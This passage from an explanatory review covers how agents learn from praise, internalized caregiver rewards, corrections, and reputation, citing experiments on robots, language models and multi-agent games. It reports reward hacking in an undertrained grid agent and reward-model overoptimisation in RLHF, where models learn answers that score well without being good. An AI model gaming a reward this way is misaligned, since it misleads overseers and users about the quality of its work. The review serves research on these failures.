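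However, rewards can change without a teacher. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which Parkinson and others repeatedly showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar with a drug that made the rats ill, so that it lost its appeal. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, which suggests that they had come to want the cue for its own sake, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli suggests that this effect evolved because planning every action up to the next meal is too complicated, and pursuing reliable signs of food is a useful shortcut. He thinks that if parents give a child cake after each exam success, the same process could make success rewarding in itself.

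Conditioned reinforcement can therefore explain how a learner acquires a new taste better than it can explain how that taste lasts. An animal gradually stops working for a cue that food no longer follows. If the cue lost 10% of its reward value each time it appeared without food, only about a tenth would remain after 22 times. Extinguished responses to a cue can return in a new place or after some time, but Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether acquired rewards do too.

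Rigoli also proposes a process closer to reward update, in which people infer what someone else is pursuing and begin to want it themselves. He finds that some research that seems to support this idea does not test it. In one experiment, reading about someone trying to earn money made participants pursue money more, but only if they already valued it. The story may only have activated a goal they already had.

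Children keep up many behaviours after rewards stop. Ho and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Cooke and others, who gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children still ate more of it than children who had only been offered it or had no contact with it. In an earlier experiment, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give their winnings to an anonymous child, and they behaved the same way two weeks later. Home studies also found that four- and five-year-olds followed their mothers' rules about toys when their mothers were absent. Two- and three-year-olds followed the rules much less.

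These findings are consistent with reward update but don't prove it. A child who tidies up alone may expect her mother to notice later, and a child who keeps eating a vegetable may have discovered that it tastes good. The stickers also came from a person, so the vegetable experiment doesn't show that the effects of social rewards last longer than those of material ones. Ho and colleagues also report that mild, infrequent feedback tends to accompany successful internalization. This could mean gentle feedback works better, or that children who readily accept a rule need less feedback.

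### An internal model of the caregiver

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner turned internalization into an algorithm. Their agent learns to predict the caregiver's rewards while she is present and uses the predictions as rewards when she is absent. They extend the usual Markov decision process with a social reward $R_s$ and an indicator $P$, which is 1 in states where the caregiver is present and 0 elsewhere. With an internal reward $R_i$, the agent's utility at each step is

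$$U = R_e + P R_s + (1-P) R_i$$

When the caregiver is present, the agent's total reward is the sum of environmental and social reward, $R_e + R_s$. When she leaves, it becomes $R_e + R_i$, where $R_i$ is the social reward predicted by the agent's internal model. If the caregiver gave 0.4 for reaching the green square and zero for everything else, and the internal model predicts those same values, the agent's objective stays the same when she leaves.

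The internal model is a neural network with the same architecture as the policy. It takes a state and an action and predicts the social reward. The agent stores the rewards it receives from the caregiver, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error of its predictions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[R_i(s_n,a_n) - R_{s,n}\right]^2$$

The average squared error can mislead here because most steps earn nothing from the caregiver. If one step in twenty earns 0.4, a useless model that always predicts zero has an error of only 0.16/20 = 0.008. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore balanced each training batch across different sizes of reward. If half of the examples in a batch earned 0.4, the same model would have an error of 0.08.

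Predicting a reward is easier than choosing a whole route, because the internal model only has to recognise whether the current action earns a reward, while the policy must produce a sequence of actions that leads to one. The model may therefore still work in a new environment where the old policy fails. If so, the agent can use the predicted rewards to learn a better policy without the caregiver.

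This process is simpler than the one Ho and colleagues describe. Their learner uses praise to infer the teacher's goal and then adopts that goal. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent learns which actions earn social reward and continues to find those actions rewarding. The two approaches give the same result when the caregiver rewards only the goal, as she did in the grid, but they can differ when she praises progress. If a mother encourages her daughter as the girl struggles to open a box, the daughter could come to value either opening boxes or struggling with them.

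### What the agent retained

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner first added the internal model to the agent in the original grids, which had three randomly placed obstacles. The agent had a discount factor of 0.99 and learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Without an internal model, the agent had soon stopped reaching the green square after the caregiver left, but with one it kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

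This result shows that the internal model had learned the caregiver's rule well enough to replace her. It doesn't show that the agent needed an internal model, because an agent that stopped learning would also have kept its behaviour. To compare the two, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner next trained agents in grids with one obstacle and tested them in grids with five. One agent kept its policy unchanged, another continued learning from its internal rewards, and a third continued learning from the caregiver's true rewards. The unchanged policy worked to some extent, but the agent with internal rewards did significantly better and was not significantly worse than the one with the caregiver's rewards.

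The agent with internal rewards again did better than the unchanged policy on several hand-designed grids, except one divided into four rooms, where all the agents already performed about as well as possible. These tests provide the best evidence for keeping a reward model after the teacher leaves, but they changed the number and arrangement of obstacles while keeping the meaning of the green square the same.

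In another task, the caregiver gave the agent a social reward when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and the agent could help by carrying it elsewhere. After the caregiver left, the agent with an internal model kept helping, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe as internalizing prosocial behaviour. This shows that the method can preserve a reward for someone else's success. However, the second player always wanted the same thing, so the agent did not have to work out what would help someone with a different goal.

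Internalization failed when the agent had too little experience of the caregiver. When its internal model was trained on one twelfth of the original data, the agent increased its internal reward but reached the green square less often. In one example from Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, it learned to circle without reaching the square. This is reward hacking, since the agent did well by its internal model but badly by the caregiver that the model was meant to imitate.

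A small prediction error can cause such a loop. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.1 for turning on the spot beside the green square. An agent that turns 20 times in an episode earns 2. If it instead spends those 20 actions reaching squares that each take one turn and three steps forward, it earns 5 × 0.265, or about 1.3. The caregiver never rewarded turning, but she is no longer there to correct the mistake.

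### The same idea in language models

The reward models that developers use to train chatbots play a similar role, because they let the language model learn from predicted preferences without a person judging each answer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual objective for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$R^{\text{PPO}}(x,y) = R_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)}$$

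Here $R_\phi$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $\pi^{\text{sft}}$ is the policy it started from. The second term penalises the policy for making an answer much more likely than it was at the start. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.46 points. This discourages the policy from moving far from the kinds of answers that people compared.

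| | Caregiver model | Usual language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Human signal | A number for an action | A choice between two answers |
| Task of the reward model | Predict the number | Give the preferred answer a higher score |
| Penalty for leaving the original policy | None in the utility | The $\beta$ term |
| After training with people ends | The agent keeps the reward model and continues learning | Users receive the policy without the reward model |

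The last row matters most for extinction. A chatbot whose weights no longer change can't unlearn politeness when users stop praising it. But like the agent in the grid that kept its policy unchanged, it also can't use a stored reward to improve when it meets an unfamiliar task.

During training, however, a fixed reward model causes the same problem as the undertrained caregiver model. As the language model changes, its answers become unlike those the reward model learned from, and it may learn to give answers that score well without being good. Wolf and colleagues studied whether repeatedly updating the reward model prevents this. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the latest language model's answers, trained a new reward model, and then trained the language model on the new reward model's scores. A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges,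 so they could measure how far the smaller reward models departed from it.

Updating the reward model helped, especially when each new model learned from the preferences collected in all the rounds so far. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. An agent that learns continuously is more like these policies. A caregiver who visited now and then could correct its internal rewards, but the agent might still have trouble losing habits it had formed in her absence.

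Developers can also use a reward model after deployment. A chatbot might generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest score, which would change which answer the user sees without changing the chatbot's policy. If the chatbot also trained on the scores, it would be much more like the agent in the grid. It could improve at new tasks, but it could also drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, with no person checking the result.

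### Less consistent teachers

The simulated caregiver followed one rule, gave the same reward every time and left abruptly. Human teachers are less consistent, and some of their habits would cause problems for the internal model. For example, most people who trained virtual dogs praised intermediate steps. An internal model that predicted such praise perfectly would also preserve any positive reward cycle the praise created, so the agent in the three-cell corridor would keep pacing after its teacher left.

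Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that people also reduce their rewards as the learner improves. Suppose the caregiver gives 0.4 for each of the first thousand visits to the green square and nothing for the next thousand, although she is still watching. If the training data includes all these visits equally, the model that minimises squared error predicts 0.2 for a visit. Reaching a square is then worthwhile only if it takes at most four steps forward, compared with eight at the full reward. The agent could avoid this by recognising that her silence no longer means indifference, but the model cannot infer that. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's framework allows the caregiver to leave gradually, but they tested only a sudden departure.

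*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) uses records of real conversations between children and caregivers to train a separate reward model for each kind of feedback, including communicative responses, such as asking what the child meant, and affective ones. Each model predicts the caregiver's response from the child's utterance and then supplies the reward for training a small language model. The researchers also used an idealised reward that targets grammatical errors directly. Separating the kinds of feedback makes sense because a parent may respond warmly to an ungrammatical sentence, and a child who internalized only the warmth would not learn grammar from it.

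Several teachers may also disagree. Suppose three people give an action +1 because the agent already likes to do it, and two give it −1 because it is harmful. An internal model trained on all five ratings would learn their average, +0.2, and the agent would continue the harmful action after everyone had left. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how reliable each evaluator is. The agent receives frequent ratings from many people and a much rarer signal, based on principles the researchers call axioms, which it uses only to check the ratings. If the check showed that the three flatterers were unreliable, the agent could ignore them and learn −1. This method requires evidence that doesn't depend on the evaluators, which the agent in the grid lacked.

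Even a well-chosen teacher's lessons can become out of date, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model has no rule for revising internalized rewards. The persistence of these rewards protects good lessons from extinction but also makes bad or outdated ones harder to remove. Suppose that after the caregiver leaves, green squares begin to do 0.3 damage per visit. The internal reward of 0.4 still outweighs the damage, so the agent keeps visiting any green square within two steps. The caregiver might have told it to stop, but its internal model still predicts the approval she would have given before the squares became harmful. People can have similar difficulty revising what they have learned. Rigoli cites evidence that they acquire most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them as adults, although major life changes may alter them.

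## Learning from corrections

A correction can save a learner a lot of trial and error because it points to a better action instead of only rating the last one. Suppose a robot can take 16 actions, only one is right, and each is equally likely to be that one. If the teacher only says "wrong" after each mistake, the robot can rule out one action at a time, so it needs 8.5 tries on average to find the right one. If the teacher names the right action after the first mistake, the robot needs at most two tries.

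A correction that names the right action saves the learner more trial and error when there are more actions to choose from. A chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of words, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which of them the user disliked. But many corrections are less specific. "Further left" or "less formal" leaves several possibilities open, and the learner still has to decide where else the correction applies. Researchers have built agents that imitate the corrected action, agents that infer what the teacher wants, and language models that learn from how they would have answered after reading the correction.

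### Imitating the corrected action

The simplest design stores each corrected action as an example to copy. Chisari and colleagues, whose robot arm also learned from a good-or-bad button, let the teacher nudge the arm with a gamepad while it moved. If the robot plans to move 2 mm forward and the teacher adds 1 mm to the left, the arm makes the combined movement. The program then saves that movement, along with the camera image and the position of the joints, as the right thing to do in that situation. Training minimises

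$$L = -q \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $q$ is the weight of the example. An uncorrected action has a weight of 1 if the teacher let it pass and 0 if the teacher marked it as bad. A corrected action has a weight equal to the number of uncorrected actions in storage divided by the number of corrected ones. With 800 uncorrected actions and 200 corrected ones, each correction counts four times.

Twelve people tested this method and several alternatives on four simulated tasks, such as unplugging a charger. The robot first copied 10 demonstrations and then practised for 100 episodes with a teacher, which took about 20 minutes. The success rates below are averages over the four tasks.

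| What the robot learned from | Average success | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 demonstrations alone | 38% | 20–78% |
| Actions that the teacher let pass | 49% | 32–81% |
| Corrected actions only | 73% | 66–80% |
| Corrected actions and all uncorrected ones | 85% | 80–92% |
| Corrected actions and those that the teacher let pass | 92% | 90–94% |

Corrections clearly helped, but the robot did best when it also had ratings. Participants used the "bad" button when they couldn't repair a mistake, for example after the robot had pushed an object out of reach, and less skilled teachers benefited most from the button. However, the comparison puts ratings at a disadvantage, because the robot that learned from ratings alone copied approved actions and ignored the rest, whereas algorithms such as TAMER and COACH also learn from disapproval.

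Some robots can learn from corrections that give only the direction in which an action should change. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's method, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, works this way. (It is also abbreviated to COACH, but it is a different algorithm.) If the 16 actions are positions in a row and the robot chose the eighth, "further right" leaves eight candidates. This is less informative than naming the position, though easier for a teacher who can see that the arm is too far left but not by how much.

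A robot can copy a correction without understanding the reason for it. If someone steers a cleaning robot out of the kitchen, the stored examples don't show whether the problem was the kitchen, the person cooking in it or the wet floor. The robot may therefore do the wrong thing when only one of these is present.

### Inferring what the teacher wants

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) treats a teacher's remarks as evidence about her reward function. In its game, a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but only the teacher can see the values. The learner assumes that each feature, such as being a blue square, has a fixed weight, and tries to infer the weights $w$ from what the teacher types.

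The learner splits each remark into a sentiment $\zeta$, which measures how positive it is, and a list $f$ of the features it concerns. It then looks for the weights that best explain the sentiment:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

This is a linear regression, in which the expected sentiment is the weighted sum of the features and $\sigma^2$ allows for noise. The features depend on the form of the remark:

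| Example | Form | Features in $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | Evaluation | Those of the objects that the learner collected |
| "Top left would have been better" | Instruction in hindsight | Those of the objects in that corner |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Description | Yellow |

Suppose the learner starts with a weight of 0 for every feature, with an uncertainty of 5, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.5. It collects equal numbers of blue squares and pink circles, and the teacher's praise has a sentiment of +13. Both weights rise to 12.5, but each is still uncertain by about 3.6 because the praise depends only on their average. If the teacher instead says, with the same sentiment, that blue squares are valuable, their weight rises to 12.7 with an uncertainty of only 0.7, and the weight of pink circles stays at 0.

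Sumers and colleagues first had 208 people play ten levels in pairs. The learner had eight seconds to collect objects on each level, and then the teacher could send messages. Evaluations appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Teachers usually started with descriptions and moved on to evaluations as the learner improved.

The researchers then built three artificial learners. The literal learner used a standard program to measure sentiment and lists of words to identify features. The pragmatic learner added two assumptions about conversation. It took a remark with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as a recommendation, and it lowered the weights of features that the teacher didn't mention. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the conversations between people. Another 148 people each taught one of these learners:

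| Learner | Average score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Human | 44.3% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Literal | 34.7% |

The pragmatic learner did nearly as well as people, even though the human learners could also see their scores. Its advantage over the literal learner was statistically significant. The neural network did about as well as the literal learner, but it misread descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data.

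In a separate test on new levels, instructions were the least useful kind of remark. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2% after learning only from descriptions, 50.4% from evaluations and 31.7% from instructions. The best corner on one level isn't necessarily the best on the next, and it may contain bad objects as well as good ones. The count of 16 actions holds only if the learner will face the same choice again. When it won't, a description of which objects are good or bad can be more useful than an instruction that was right for the previous level.

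This design depends on the learner having a suitable list of features. Sumers and colleagues could list a few colours and shapes by hand, but a household robot would need a much longer list, and a person may object to something that isn't on it.

### Corrections and social rules

The same approach can teach a robot to respect rules while it pursues a goal. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot on a 5-by-10 grid that had to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms. The robot estimated a reward for each of five colours of cell and planned its route from these estimates. When the teacher named the correct action, the robot adjusted the estimates to make that action more likely. When the teacher rated an action, the adjustment made it more or less likely, in proportion to the rating.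 Because the robot estimates rewards by colour, what it learns about one prohibited room applies to every room of that colour.

The simulated teachers mixed instructions and ratings at random in different proportions. A higher share of instructions tended to reduce rule-breaking, and a higher share of ratings tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% ratings seemed the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

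The kind of rating mattered too. Ratings based on the advantage under the robot's current policy worked poorly in this experiment. With these ratings, far-sighted robots reached the goal but broke many rules, while short-sighted ones broke few rules but hardly ever reached the goal. Far-sighted robots learned to reach the goal while breaking few rules when the ratings compared their latest action with ideal behaviour and penalised immediate violations.

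The experiment involved no people, so it shows that a robot can combine the two signals but not that human teachers would provide a good mixture of them. Hsiung and colleagues point out that people also disagree about norms. A robot that receives conflicting instructions may need to ask which rule applies.

### Learning from a revised answer

Language models can often fix an answer after a user complains about it. The third design uses this ability for training. The model answers a question, the user replies, and the same model reconsiders the question with the reply included. Training then makes the model's behaviour without the reply more like its behaviour with it.

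*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does this without generating a new answer. The model goes back over its original answer and calculates how the user's reply $o$ changes the probability of each token $y_i$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the token. The result serves as that token's advantage. For the user who asked for only YES or NO and received a full sentence, suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers that of the next word from 0.6 to 0.03. The advantages are +0.12 and −3.0, so training keeps the "YES" and discourages the rest, whereas a single score for the whole answer would have treated both alike.

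Other methods have the model write a full revision. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired each revision with the original answer and used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the revision.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns improved a model's second answer, given after feedback, but barely changed its first. This doesn't help a user who wants a good answer straight away, so they trained the model to give the revised answer on its first attempt.

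They also had to choose what to compare the revisions with. Suppose a model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, and feedback then leads it to eight correct revisions. If each revision is compared with the average revision, it scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing. Comparing it with the average first attempt instead gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training makes all eight revisions more likely. Song and colleagues report that this method beat standard training on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, as did training the model to predict the criticism as an additional task.

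### Do corrections beat scores?

Users give far more corrections than praise. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request and included some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. The 26.5% overstates the number of complaints because it includes messages that only clarified what the user wanted. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of users' messages.

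Several experiments compare corrections with scores alone. Jin and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on revisions that followed users' comments, and another on scores from a general reward model. *OpenClaw-RL* used language models to play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher with different preferences, and counted how many sessions passed before the agent satisfied them without a reminder. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a larger model criticise a small model's mathematics step by step.

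| Experiment | Measure | Scores only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Wins against ChatGPT's answers in real users' conversations | 47.9% | 52.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single instructions | 77.0% | 35.2% |
| *OpenClaw-RL* | Sessions needed (fewer is better) | 14.1 | 29.7 alone, 10.3 combined with scores |
| Kara and Ersoy | Correct answers to hard mathematics problems | 19.7% | 35.8% |

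Jin and colleagues' results depend heavily on the test. They attribute the gap on AlpacaEval to its single, challenging instructions, which differ from the longer conversations in the training data. Even in users' own conversations, the comments accounted for less than half of the improvement. Training on answers rewritten without the user's comment raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 46.3%, and including the comment added another 5.7 points.

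In *OpenClaw-RL*, corrections worked poorly alone because many user replies, such as "thanks, looks good", provide a score but no instructions. Combining scores and corrections led to the fastest learning when the three simulated users shared one model. When each user had a separate model, the combination needed 15.0 sessions, about the same as two systems that stored notes about the user and left the model unchanged.

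Kara and Ersoy found the largest gain, but on a small test. They sampled 12 answers to each of 30 problems, so the percentages correspond to 71 and 129 correct answers out of 360. They also used the same 30 problems to choose the best stage of training. The critic could see a worked solution, which contains much more information than a score.

Their experiment also shows that the wording of a correction matters. Showing the model the worked solution led to 110 correct answers. The solution was worded differently from the model's own attempt, so it lowered the probability of the model's correct steps as well as its mistakes. The critic avoided this by copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting only what was wrong. Writing "this step is correct" without copying the step still made the model less likely to repeat that step.

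*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* tests the method on ordinary users' replies but doesn't compare it with training on scores. Training on 14,000 conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9%, with small gains on the other benchmarks. A model half the size improved more on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding questions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced the underlying method, found that it helped larger models more and that, for weaker models, it could do worse than training on scores. The model learns from its own revision, so it gains little if it can't use the correction well.

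### Where corrections go wrong

A user who asks for a more formal version of a work email may want formality only in that email, in every work email or in everything the chatbot writes. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, such a request lowers the probability of words like "Hey" and "Quick". Training on the request would make later work emails more formal too, even one to a close friend at the office.

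The tests of personalisation mostly avoid this problem because the simulated users kept the same preferences from task to task, so applying a correction widely was usually right. In one experiment, the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges and the model soon adapted, which suggests that a user can undo a mistaken generalisation by continuing to object. Real preferences can also depend on the subject. Jin and colleagues found users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick conclusions in everyday advice. Their method has the model read a short summary of each user's history before answering, and this summary can record such exceptions.

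Corrections can also be wrong. Suppose a teacher choosing among 16 actions names the right one 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random. A learner that copies every correction will be wrong one time in five. But if two such teachers independently name the same action, that action is right more than 99% of the time, because random mistakes seldom coincide. Agreement is much weaker evidence when teachers share a misconception or prefer a flattering answer to a true one.

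Jin and colleagues found that poor feedback could remove most of the benefit of training on revisions. Unfiltered revisions improved their model by only 2.5 points in users' conversations, compared with 23.4 points after filtering. The filter used a reward model to discard revisions that scored lower than the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Their method therefore learned from corrections but relied on scores to select them. This protects the model from bad advice but can also discard good advice that the reward model scores too low.

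*OpenClaw-RL* had a similar problem with the hints it extracted from replies. In a test with a larger model, choosing a hint at random raised the number of sessions from about 12 to 16, no better than using scores alone. The system does better when it chooses the hint that changes the model's most likely words least. This makes training more stable, but it may also favour cautious hints when the answer needs a major change.

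Many users leave without correcting anything. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* couldn't use about 6,000 of its 20,000 available conversations because they ended after one answer. Presumably some of these users were satisfied and others gave up. A model trained only on replies learns from the people who complain, whose tastes may differ from those of other users.

Jin and colleagues' second method covers some of these cases. It uses a user's earlier conversations to predict what they would like, scores 64 possible answers against that prediction, and trains the model to prefer the best to the worst. In users' conversations, this worked about as well as learning from their comments, winning 51.3% of comparisons. But the researchers kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and the method has little information about someone who asks only one question.

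## Reputation and sanctions among learning agents

Praise and correction usually come from someone who is trying to teach, but reputation forms whether or not anyone is teaching. Researchers mostly study reputation in groups of learning agents that would all benefit from cooperating but could each gain by leaving the effort to the others.

To learn from its reputation, an agent has to connect an act with a reward that comes later and depends on other agents' choices. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, using a donation game. At each step, a donor decides how much to give a recipient, and the donor loses less reward than the recipient gains. The recipient then publishes a signal about the donor, which later donors can consult before they give. Suppose agent A loses reward by giving generously to B, and B publishes a good signal. Ten steps later,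 C reads the signal and gives generously to A, and A gains reward. By then A has dealt with several other agents, and C's choice also depends on the rest of A's record.

An ordinary algorithm learns from the rewards that follow its actions, so it can find this connection only by averaging over many episodes in which other things also vary. Giving lowers the agent's reward immediately and with certainty, so the algorithm can easily settle on never giving. The effects also branch. A's signal about B changes how C treats B, B then judges C, and the consequences may pass through several more agents before they reach A again. Lin and colleagues call tracing all these effects the influence attribution problem.

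### How much reputation has to count

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between individual and shared interests. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table gives the payoff to one of them:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever the partner does. Yet two agents that both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 2.

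Suppose that agents play this game many times with changing partners, and that the designer adds an agent's reputation, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, to its payoff in every round. Each cooperative act puts +1 in the agent's record and each defection puts −1. Its reputation is the average of the last $K$ entries, so one defection lowers it by $2/K$ in each of the next $K$ rounds. If nobody treats the agent differently because of its record, cooperation pays when

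$$\beta\,\frac{2}{K}\left(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^K\right) > 1$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The weight has to exceed these values:

| Discount factor | Record of 1 act | Record of 10 acts | Record of 50 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Even a very patient agent needs a weight above 0.5. A long record makes reputation more stable, but it spreads the penalty for one defection over so many rounds that an impatient agent has little reason to avoid defecting.

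The required weight falls if other agents respond. Suppose the next partner has heard about the defection with probability $q$ and defects in return, after which everyone forgets the matter. The agent then gets 0 for cooperating instead of 2, so its expected loss is $2\gamma q$, and cooperation pays when

$$2\gamma q + \beta\,\frac{2}{K}\left(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^K\right) > 1$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a record of ten acts, the weight has to exceed 0.85 if no partner hears about a defection, but only 0.39 if 30% of partners do. If more than about 56% hear, an agent that maximises task reward alone should cooperate, but it still has to learn how its acts affect its partners.

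The bonus in this example depends on the level of an agent's reputation. Rewarding changes in reputation instead, with the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues proposed, wouldn't solve the dilemma, because it doesn't change which action is best.

### Reputation as an added reward

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, tested this kind of bonus with the same payoffs. Each agent learned by a version of Q-learning from the reward

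$$R_i = r_i + \beta E_i$$

where $r_i$ is its payoff and $E_i$ is its reputation, from −1 to +1. They set $\beta$ to 1 in every experiment. In each round, 15 agents split at random into three tables of five. Each agent chose one action and received its average payoff against the other four at its table.

Every agent in the group approved of an agent that cooperated. When an agent defected, those that had cooperated disapproved of it, while other defectors formed no opinion. Agents could then gossip by averaging their opinions with those of other agents within a set distance. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputation and consistently defected without it.

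Most of this result follows from the payoffs. In a group that cooperates, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 + 1 = 3 per round once its reputation settles, while one that always defects gets 3 − 1 = 2. Among defectors, a lone cooperator gets 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a defector with a blank record. With the bonus, cooperating is never worse than defecting and usually better, so the game is no longer a dilemma. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to cooperate when a designer rewards them for it. It provides less evidence about whether they can learn that a bad reputation will reduce the help they receive later.

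How far gossip travelled made little difference in this game. Wu and Silva suggest this is because agents soon met most of the group anyway. Another likely reason is that each agent's bonus was based on the whole population's opinions, even when agents did not share those opinions with one another.

Gossip mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples on a grid. Apples regrow faster when more remain nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Without reputation, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to take apples faster than they grew. With reputation, the average rose above 110. Agents harvested more and the apples lasted longer when opinions spread more widely.

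Spreading every opinion to everyone made harvests less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that the whole population then attacked any agent with a bad reputation, which left it little chance to recover. Gossip among neighbours kept most of the benefits without this inequality.

However, the rules for judging behaviour in Harvest already contained much of the solution. An agent lost standing if it ate one of the last two apples an observer could see, and gained standing if it stood next to one of them and left it alone. The agents had to learn how to act on these judgements, but they did not have to work out that sparing the last apples was good for the group.

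### Comparing oneself with the group

A designer can also reward an agent for how its contribution compares with those of others. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* to model people playing Clean Up, a game in which five players collect apples from an orchard while pollution builds up in a nearby river. Pollution slows the apples' growth and, above a certain level, stops it. Any player can clean the river, but not while collecting apples.

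The agents learned from the reward

$$r = r_e - k_{\text{below}}\max(\bar{x} - x,\, 0) - k_{\text{above}}\max(x - \bar{x},\, 0)$$

Here $r_e$ comes mostly from apples, $x$ measures how much the agent has recently cleaned, and $\bar{x}$ is the group's average. The penalty for cleaning less than average, $k_{\text{below}}$, was about 2.7 per unit, and the penalty for cleaning more, $k_{\text{above}}$, was about 0.18. Falling behind therefore hurt about 15 times as much as doing more than one's share. Hughes and colleagues intended the first penalty to represent people's dislike of having a worse reputation than their peers, and the second to represent their dislike of being exploited. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces people's concern with status and norms to an innate reward for being thought well of.)

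This motive never gives an agent a positive reward. It also gives no penalty if nobody cleans, because everyone then matches an average of zero. But once one agent cleans, the others fall below the average and incur the larger penalty. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe the motive as a nudge that helps the group discover cleaning during training. By the end of training, it contributed little to the agents' total reward, most of which came from apples.

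The researchers compared the agents with 120 people, who played in groups of five for seven rounds under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike and people could see only their own bar. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition and imitated anonymity by adding heavy noise to the information about who had cleaned.

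People and agents both cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. For the agents, the design almost guarantees this, since the noise spoils the comparison that motivates them. Identifiable players could have divided the river into territories, but both the people and the agents took turns cleaning. This is better evidence for the model, because the reward formula includes nothing about turns. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover, because a player who sees a cleaner leave the river soon finds fewer apples in the orchard. Players moving at random would rarely each stay in a separate stretch of river long enough to learn that territories work.

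In the human experiment, identifiable players could both recognise one another and see a running score of everyone's cleaning, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that a motive other than reputation might explain the results. Their agents compared amounts of cleaning directly and did not need to infer what anyone thought of them.

### Reputation as a control on learning

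Reputation can also affect how an agent learns. A Q-learning agent usually takes the action it values most, but explores by choosing at random some of the time. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, made this exploration rate depend on the agent's standing among its neighbours:

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_0^{\,1 + \tanh\left[\eta\,\frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}\right]}$$

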